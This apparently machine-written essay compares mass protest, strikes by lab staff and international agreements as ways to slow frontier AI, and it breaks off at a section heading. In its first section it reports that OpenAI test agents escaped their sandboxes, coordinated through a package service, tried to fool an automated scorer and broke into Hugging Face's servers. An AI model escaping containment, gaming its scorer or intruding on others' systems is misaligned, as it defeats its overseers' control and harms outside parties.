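# Nonviolent ways to slow frontier AI: mass movements, strikes by AI lab staff and international agreements compared

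## What slowing frontier AI means and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. Some people want these companies to slow down or pause because they fear that the models will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Others answer that a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI and let less careful rivals take the lead.

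There are three main peaceful ways to slow frontier AI. Public movements can press governments and companies to act, the researchers who build the models can strike, and states can agree on limits. Technical safety work is an alternative that does not aim to change the pace of development. It is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and on detecting when they do not.

### What frontier AI runs on

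Building a frontier model requires chips, electricity, skilled researchers, a lot of money, and a government that allows the work. The three routes affect different requirements.

Chips and electricity provide compute, the computing work needed to train or run a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists chip fabrication and the expansion of electricity grids among the things that might set the pace of progress. Most plans for an international agreement start with chips because they are physical objects that governments can count. Local campaigns against data centres also act on compute, by opposing the buildings where the chips run.

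Researchers are scarce in a different way. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn to put the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about 26,000 in July 2026, a figure cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That count includes all staff, so the number who design and run the training of new models must be much smaller. A strike directly affects only this input.

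AI funding is harder to disrupt. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and a record third of American wealth is tied to the same shares. A movement can try to frighten investors or turn customers away, but millions of savers have a financial reason to dislike a slowdown.

The remaining input is legal permission, and the United States places very few conditions on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, complained of "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In the same article, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, objected that reporting dangerous incidents is still voluntary for companies. Movements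 mostly aim at legal permission because a government can withdraw it from every company on its territory at once, and a treaty extends that power across borders.

### The Hugging Face incident

Kokotajlo and Subramanyam were both reacting to an event of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flawed software. It ran them as agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers with no route to the internet. On 8 July agents escaped through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service as a message board. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted about 1,200 agents communicating there and about 700 joining the attack that followed, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many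 of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and acknowledged that its agents were responsible on 21 July. Reuters, as relayed in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, dated the first escape attempts to 9 July, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, written in September, dated the breach to August. OpenAI's technical report resolves most of these differences: 9 July was the date of a further escape, the breach happened in July, and the "two months"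 in some press accounts are counted from May, when agents in earlier training runs first left each other notes and reached the internet.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it suspended part of its training. Within about a week, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on slowing AI development, and by September heads of the companies were also calling for a slowdown.

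### Pause, pacing, conditional pause and ban

People who say "slow down" can mean quite different things, and a good many arguments about it are between people picturing different policies.

A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a set time or until set conditions are met. OpenAI's halt after the incident was narrow. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, but continued other research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the halt to the incident and to early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

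Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without a full halt. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described it as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, in a comment reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Her description sets no fixed delay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would have developers agree not to cross a given level of measured capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The AI Futures Project instead proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

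Mowshowitz points out that the petitioners avoided "pause" and "shutdown" and asked only for the tools to pace development later, so that people who didn't yet see a case for slowing down could sign.

Under a conditional pause, a developer promises to stop if all the other leading developers stop too. Anthropic made a weaker statement in June, writing that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it did not specify these itself.

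A ban forbids some class of system with no end date. A pause with conditions that nobody can meet is a ban in practice. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (getting such a system to do what people intend), so a pause "until alignment is solved" would have no visible end. Some supporters of slowing would accept that, but some who signed the July petition said explicitly that they did not want to stop forever.

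### The race as a game

Hardly anyone in the industry defends the present speed as ideal. The usual defence is that anyone who slowed down alone would only lose the race. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly given what the others do, but all of them would have preferred a different result.

In this example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are made up, and their order matters more than their exact values.

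| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because a developer who is certain that its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

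Winning alone might be worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner of a reckless race may lose control of what it has built and suffer the disaster along with everyone else. Racing would then still be the best reply to a developer that races, but slowing would be the best reply to one that slows. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, everyone slowing and everyone racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

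Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If winning alone is worth *w* instead of 2, with *w* below 3, the threshold becomes 1/(4 − *w*). A needs to be about 67% sure that B will slow when *w* is 2.5, and about 91% sure when *w* is 2.9. When *w* is 3, A would have to be certain, and above 3 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

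In an assurance game, letting each side see what the other is doing may be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty that takes more than 1 off the cheater's payoff of 4. Quick detection can also deter cheating when the game continues over time, because if B notices within weeks that A is racing and starts racing too, A never gets the full payoff.

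Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". His remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often read them, and an assurance game without trust equally well, because in both games the best reply to a rival who races is to race. To tell which game he has in mind, we would need to know what he would want if China did stop.

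In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Anthropic's conditional pause suggests a similar preference. If they are sincere, these are assurance-game preferences. But a developer that would rather keep going while others slow down also gains by professing them, since a rival that believes it may slow down and let it win. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed in September to tech companies' long record of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

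Developers' actions are somewhat better evidence than their statements. OpenAI has slowed alone, and Altman and Brockman wrote that a further halt in September hurt its competitive position. A developer in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not slow down alone. But a short stop to fix its own security might benefit a developer overall, so it is hard to infer how OpenAI would behave in a long one.

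The real race also has more than two players. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all five kept to it would be only 59%. The players are also unequal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes a mutual halt especially hard to achieve, because both countries have a reason to keep racing.

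### Recursive self-improvement and the deadline

All of this would be easier with more time, but time may be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

Nobody has fully automated AI development, but AI already does parts of it. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist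 Jakub Pachocki*.

Code output is a poor guide to how fast models improve. The best outside measurement comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two large caveats: Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain.

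What happens next is disputed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, counts against a fast takeoff because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review new code as fast as it is produced.

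Even on the modest reading, every route has less time to work. A law that takes two years to pass now arrives after about four years' worth of progress at the old rate. A strike withholds human work, so it weakens as AI takes over that work. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and a lead that compounds makes secret cheating more tempting. Compute is the input that stays scarce longest. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods set the pace, so whoever controls the chips could still slow development after researchers no longer could.

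### Five tests for comparing the routes

A slowdown should be measured by the delay that remains after companies have worked around the obstacle. OpenAI has published an unusually clear example. It restricted work on Astra on 7 August, and over the following week the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59.2%. Most of the freed computing power went to its other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

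"Numbers needed" means how many people or states must take part for a route to work at all. An agreement could need as few as two, since Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Speed is how long a route takes, from its start, to begin slowing AI development, and it needs to do so before the forecast dates of 2027 and 2028. A single company can stop immediately, but Anthropic observed that this mainly changes which developer leads. The comparison therefore also considers reach over rivals, which is whether a route slows developers who never agreed to it, including those in other countries.

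Durability is how long the slowdown lasts after the alarm that prompted it has faded and maintaining it has become harder. Delaying superintelligence until 2040 would require a slowdown that lasts through at least three American presidential elections.

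## How protest changes policy, and why nonviolence matters

Protest can slow frontier AI only by changing what someone else decides, usually a legislator or regulator and sometimes an executive. A march doesn't itself take away an AI company's chips, money or researchers. Several steps link a protest to a policy decision, and researchers have measured most of them separately.

### From the street to a changed decision

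Almost nobody sees a protest in person, so protesters need attention in the press or online. Researchers measure this attention by counting newspaper articles, web searches and social media posts. Civil rights organisers in the 1960s often held demonstrations in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations.

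Opinion is what people think about an issue once they have noticed it, and surveys measure it directly. Salience is how important voters consider the issue compared with others, and it can rise sharply while opinion barely changes. American pollsters track salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. The share naming civil rights rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. This suggests that a movement may have only months in which politicians feel the pressure.

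Politicians pay attention to how much voters care about an issue, because those who care may vote on it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaign group PauseAI but asked it for more public support. They were raising money for PauseAI at the time, but the problem they describe is common. They also borrow a checklist from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On that view, many badly written letters can influence a legislator more than one excellent briefing, because the legislator can count them.

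Researchers can judge whether the electoral threat is real from vote shares, donations and retirements. If it is, elites may start to split, with legislators breaking with their party or business leaders and officials no longer defending the existing policy. Researchers look for these splits in speeches and recorded votes. Schürmann found that German legislators posted more about climate change and raised it more in parliamentary debates after Fridays for Future protests in their districts, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026).

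Speeches don't always lead to laws. But the same review cites work by Agnone on American environmental legislation between 1960 and 1998, which found that protest directly affected policy. Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such results.

### Rain on the Tea Party

It is hard to tell whether protest causes any of this, because big crowds tend to gather where opinion is already moving. If districts with large rallies later elect different politicians, the rallies may have had no effect on the result.

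In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to get around the problem. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, drawing between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Organisers chose the date because tax returns were due, not because of the weather. Among counties equally likely to have rain at that time of year, it was close to chance which ones got rain that day.

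Rain cut the share of a county's population at the rally by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average turnout of 0.16%. A year later, the share of people working as local Tea Party organisers was 0.0077 percentage points lower in the rainy counties. Dividing this by the drop in turnout gives roughly nine extra organisers for every hundred extra protesters. Turnout at the following year's rallies was 0.065 percentage points lower in those counties, so the same calculation gives 79 extra protesters in 2010 for every hundred extra in 2009.

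Rain reduced newspaper coverage of the movement by 20–25% in the week of the rallies. A 0.1-percentage-point increase in the share of people protesting raised the Republican share of the 2010 vote by 1.9 points. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and dry weather at a rally made Democratic incumbents more likely to retire.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a small crowd. Madestam and colleagues think people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours. If politicians had only been using crowd size to judge what voters already thought, the effect should have faded, because rain on one afternoon changes the crowd without reflecting voters' views, and politicians would have corrected the mistake as better information came in. The researchers found no such fading.

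The division is valid only if rain affects politics only through the number of people who attend. Rain may also make a rally shorter and gloomier, in which case the estimates overstate each protester's effect, although a good rally would still be worthwhile. Two checks support the basic result. Rain on the day of the rallies was not significantly related to how counties had voted in 2008, and rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 never produced as large an effect.

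The Tea Party also had a major party ready to receive its voters and an election nineteen months away. A movement without a party's support would find it harder to win legislative seats through protest.

### Marches and riots in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow compared presidential votes in American counties that were at least 90% white, based on whether a black-led protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. Nonviolent protests nearby raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

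Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of protest. After the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, and people stayed at home where it rained. By this method, violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. More conventional comparisons for the same month gave 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, using an effect of about two points, and Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three quarters of the runs.

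Newspaper coverage seems to explain much of the difference. In Wasow's data, a rise in nonviolent protest predicted more front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights. When police attacked peaceful marchers, coverage grew and stayed focused on the marchers' rights. Reporters wrote about disorder when protesters used violence, even if the police had also been violent.

These results are an uncertain guide to protest today for two reasons. Wasow had no usable rainfall test for peaceful protest, so his finding that it helped depends on how well he matched the counties. Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and took place near a peak of racial tension.

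### Weaker results since 2017

Newer evidence is more discouraging. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, the environment and women's rights. They tracked Twitter posts, Google searches, frequent surveys, election results and politicians' behaviour. Most of the waves set off a lot of activity online but had minimal effects on almost everything else.

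The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. They increased support for the Democratic Party and led to more legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break rules have more impact than orderly ones. They also found that protests rarely cause a backlash unless they turn violent.

It isn't clear how to reconcile this with the Tea Party. One possibility is that Americans had chosen sides on guns and immigration long before 2017, so few were still open to persuasion. Opinions about AI are newer and may change more easily, but that is a guess. Another possibility is that the Tea Party rallies mattered because they created local groups, which national outrage often doesn't. Research cited by Brookings found that cities with large, sustained and well-organised Black Lives Matter protests adopted more police reforms,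 such as limits on the use of force, but those cities may already have been keener on reform.

Climate protest has a better record in published studies. A review of 50 studies found that it shifted opinion and press coverage without a backlash, according to Environmental Health News' *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think*. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that find none, so counting favourable studies probably overstates how well protest works.

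### The 3.5% rule

Activists often hear that they need 3.5% of the population. One organiser called this figure "kind of a golden rule" in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). In the United States, it equals about 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump in October 2025, among the largest in the country's history, drew nearly 7 million, or about 2%.

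Professor Erica Chenoweth's rule grew out of a comparison of violent and nonviolent uprisings. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, the figures were 51% and 26%.

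Chenoweth argues that peaceful campaigns succeed more often because far more people can join them. A large and varied crowd has relatives and friends in the police, the army and business, and some of them stop cooperating with the government. Serbian security forces, for example, refused orders to shoot demonstrators in 2000. The 3.5% figure is based on the largest single event in each campaign. No government in the data survived once that share of the population had taken part in such an event.

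Other scholars have criticized the data. Alexei Anisin argues that the dataset omits failed nonviolent uprisings, successful violent ones, and the role that sticks, stones and burning cars played in some revolutions. Chenoweth has since expanded and corrected it.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), first circulated in 2020, Chenoweth also cautions that the figure describes past campaigns and does not promise that the next one will work. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 drew more than 6% of the population and failed decisively, while most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. The campaigners in the data drew large crowds after years of organising and weren't aiming for a particular number. Chenoweth, quoted by Commons Library, says nobody knows whether the rule will hold for movements that aim for the threshold without that preparation.

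The largest problem with applying the rule to AI is that its data cover only attempts to bring down governments or win territory. Chenoweth left out thousands of campaigns for policy changes and warns that the rule may not apply to them. A smaller crowd might be enough to change a policy, because a government loses far less by giving up a policy than by giving up power. But an elected government can also wait for the crowd to go home and point out that it won the last election, so a larger crowd might be needed.

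Fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded since 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s. The share of the population at the average campaign's largest event also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Chenoweth attributes the decline mostly to the movements, which now use social media to gather crowds quickly but have little organisation left afterwards. They also rely too much on marches and too little on strikes and other kinds of noncooperation, which put more pressure on their opponents.

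### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest precedent for a movement to stop a technology race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Both countries would stop together, and each would be able to check on the other. The freeze would not have removed any existing warheads. These terms made the demand easy to explain and hard to dismiss as surrender.

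The nuclear freeze campaign spread through local votes. In March 1982, more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed the freeze. On 12 June, up to a million people gathered in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. A million people would have been a little over 0.4% of the population, about an eighth of what the 3.5% rule would require.

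The US House of Representatives came within two votes of endorsing the freeze in August 1982 and passed a resolution in its favour by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution had no legal force, and the Senate blocked its own version that October. Polls consistently found large majorities for the freeze, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election against Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, who supported it. Most voters agreed with the movement but cared more about other issues.

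The freeze itself never happened. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe on schedule in late 1983, the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, and American nuclear tests continued until 1992. Reagan also gave frightened voters something else to hope for when he announced a missile defence programme in March 1983.

But the campaign changed what the White House thought was politically possible. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later recalled that officials had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to Reagan's re-election and to congressional support for their weapons programme. In June 1982 Reagan opened talks with the Soviet Union on cutting long-range weapons, and he began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. Congress later limited the new MX missile to 50, half of what Reagan had wanted. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole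 class of missiles, which went further than a freeze, although Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 surely had more to do with that than the protest in New York.

The campaign's slow pace is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it. It took about three years to get from Forsberg's draft to a House vote, and seven to get to a treaty. If the forecasts of self-improving AI in 2027 or 2028 are right, a movement starting from scratch would be too late, though one that already has members and a clear demand might still act in time.

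### Violence against AI companies

In 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It seems to have been the first violent attack in the name of AI safety. At about the same time, somebody fired into the house of a councilman who had supported a data centre, though it was unclear whether AI was the motive. Campaigners for slowing AI condemned the attack on Altman, but some critics blamed them for it.

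Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, had an explicit policy of nonviolence, and its members liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's book. In November 2025, by the group's account, its co-founder Sam Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused him access to money, and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police and warned the AI companies. On 21 November it found his home unlocked and empty. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told staff to take off their badges when leaving. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people there. He was still missing when Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, described the case in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

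Weiss-Blatt blames talk of imminent extinction. Someone who believes OpenAI is about to kill everyone may see almost anything done to stop it as a small sacrifice, and someone who is already unstable may act on that. Campaigners reply that describing a danger they believe is real isn't incitement, and that environmentalists have warned of catastrophe for decades with very little violence against people. Both points can be true, and a couple of cases can't tell us how much the rhetoric contributed. They do show that a written policy of nonviolence won't restrain every member.

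Most people would reject firebombing a home without a strategic reason, but *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists many. It argues that one attack could make everyone who worries about AI look like an extremist, and that politicians would then cancel meetings with them. Payment companies and venues might cut campaigners off, and the police would have grounds to watch them. AI companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, keep more research secret and treat worried employees as threats, which would make a strike or a leak from inside less likely. The essay also argues that China would refuse to deal with any movement it associated with violence, and that intimidation would fail because thousands of researchers on several continents work on AI.

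The strength of the evidence for these arguments varies widely. Wasow's results support the claim about reputation, and Chenoweth found that violence at the edges of a movement tends to bring indiscriminate repression. Governments sometimes plant agents in movements to provoke such violence. The predictions about audits and China are plausible but untested. The essay's suggestion that frightened executives would build AI faster to feel safe seems the weakest of its claims, since they might equally well become more cautious.

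### The radical flank effect

The best argument on the other side is that extremists can make moderates look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. A politician who refuses to meet a moderate campaign group may change her mind when the alternative is a group that blocks roads.

There is some evidence that disruptive protest can raise support for more moderate groups. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a major road around London. Two weeks later, according to a study described by Grist, public support for the much more moderate Friends of the Earth had risen. James Ozden, one of the researchers, compared the effect to a "good-cop, bad-cop approach". The study relied on surveys taken before and after the protest, and people who know a survey is about climate protest may give the answer they think the researchers want.

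Just Stop Oil annoyed many drivers by sitting in roads but did not attack them, so its results can't justify throwing a firebomb at someone's house. Commons Library's summary of Chenoweth's work on violence distinguishes organised armed violence, which appears to make an otherwise peaceful movement less likely to succeed, from unarmed violence by groups, for which the results are more ambiguous.

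A few studies do find that riots brought gains. Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and shifted them to the left on local ballot measures about education. Other researchers have linked the unrest of the 1960s to higher welfare spending under certain conditions. In Gethin and Pons' data, the George Floyd protests, which included some rioting, were the only wave that clearly affected politics. But in all of these cases, a large part of the population shared the rioters' grievance and politicians had something to offer them, whereas a lone attacker who wants to stop AI has neither advantage.

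A small number of arsons and spiked trees were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into common use, and it still colours how people see environmentalists who have never broken a law. This suggests that a violent faction can hurt the mainstream movement even if the two stay separate. One reader of the LessWrong essay had objected that a violent faction would keep its distance from the mainstream, and argued that radical environmentalists have done so without hurting ordinary climate groups.

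Peaceful disruption is harder for campaigners to judge than violence. Stop AI has staged blockades, and its co-founder Guido Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. These actions resemble the climate protests that seem to have helped moderate groups. PauseAI is the obvious moderate group to benefit, but it rejects illegal protest for itself and refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

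## The movement against frontier AI: size, demands and public opinion

The organised movement against frontier AI began in 2023 and is still small. Its best-known groups are PauseAI, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race, Pull the Plug and ControlAI. They all think AI companies have too much freedom, but they make different demands of different people.

### What each group demands

PauseAI has the widest reach, with organised supporters in more than 15 countries. It wants a worldwide pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding treaty enforced by a permanent body. Da Rui and Fournes, who help to run PauseAI, would switch to a better way of preventing catastrophe if someone found one, but they think a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

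Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Morgan (2026), who met the group's members for the magazine UnHerd, reports that they wanted a jury of ordinary people to hear about the threat of extinction at the trial of members who had blocked OpenAI's front door. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage at a public event and handed Sam Altman a subpoena to appear at that trial.

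Stop the AI Race is led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher. Its website makes a single demand, which Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reproduces: the head of every major lab must publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. This is again a conditional pause, and a chief executive who is sure that rivals will never stop could promise it without expecting to have to pause.

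Pull the Plug is mostly concerned with what AI is already doing. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people deliberate on a policy, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. The complaints in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* include misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and the spread of data centres, but not extinction. An assembly might well decide to slow frontier AI, or it might only restrict how people use it.

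ControlAI briefs politicians directly, commissions polls and campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. PauseAI sees this as complementary to its own work of organising voters.

The movement against frontier AI has very little money. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that AI investors and executives fund to support candidates friendly to the industry, has reported raising more than $75 million.

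### How many people march

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had taken part, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, which is compatible with those figures because it includes people at a discussion after the march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which is surely too high. PauseAI's protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

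Crowds in San Francisco have been about the same size. Trazzi said nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race's protest march in March, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. For the next march, on 11 July, Financial Express reported about 400 people, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* used a lower count from the San Francisco Chronicle. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face that same day, but nobody outside knew about it yet, so the incident can't explain the larger crowd.

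The biggest march so far took place in London on 21 November, when PauseAI UK led a crowd from the BBC to Downing Street to ask for a treaty. CiudadCCS' *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about 1,000 people, most of them young, while News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported only "hundreds". Two weeks later Pull the Plug marched the same route with the support of Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported hundreds of people at that march too.

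### Thirteen doublings

PauseAI UK has reported that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. If it needed the 3.5% of the population in Chenoweth's rule, it would have to draw about 2.4 million people in Britain, or 8,000 times the crowd of 300 in February. At that rate, this would take about thirteen doublings, or a little over seven and a half years, so the movement would reach the threshold in the autumn of 2033. By the end of 2028, when AI may already be doing much of its own development, a march would draw about 8,700 people.

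The calculation is very sensitive to a few uncertain head counts. If the crowd grew from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November, it doubled about every five months. But PauseAI UK's organisers thought only half of the February marchers were theirs. Growth from 150 to 1,000 means doubling about every three months, and at that rate 2.4 million people would march in late 2029. If "hundreds" in November meant 500, growth from the full 300 means doubling about once a year, and the crowd would not reach 2.4 million until 2039.

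Exponential growth is also easiest at the start. The first PauseAI UK protest, in 2023, had two people, according to its director Joseph Miller in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A group that small can double by inviting friends. To keep doubling, it later has to recruit people who have never been to a protest and don't much want to go to one. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has observed that even people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

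But movements often grow in jumps. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from an AI company and warned about extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Da Rui and Fournes call this a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase they take from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements. In such a moment, far more people want to take part than the movement has ever had as members. PauseAI's strategy is to have an organisation ready to receive them. The nuclear freeze movement grew from one researcher's draft to a protest of a million people in New York in about two years, faster than doubling every seven months would have predicted.

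Signing up is much easier than marching, though. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November crowd was at most a twentieth as large. And 3.5% may be the wrong target for a campaign about policy. To match the New York march relative to population, a British march would need about 300,000 people. If crowds doubled every seven months, starting from 1,000, reaching that size would still take until 2031.

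### Hunger strikes

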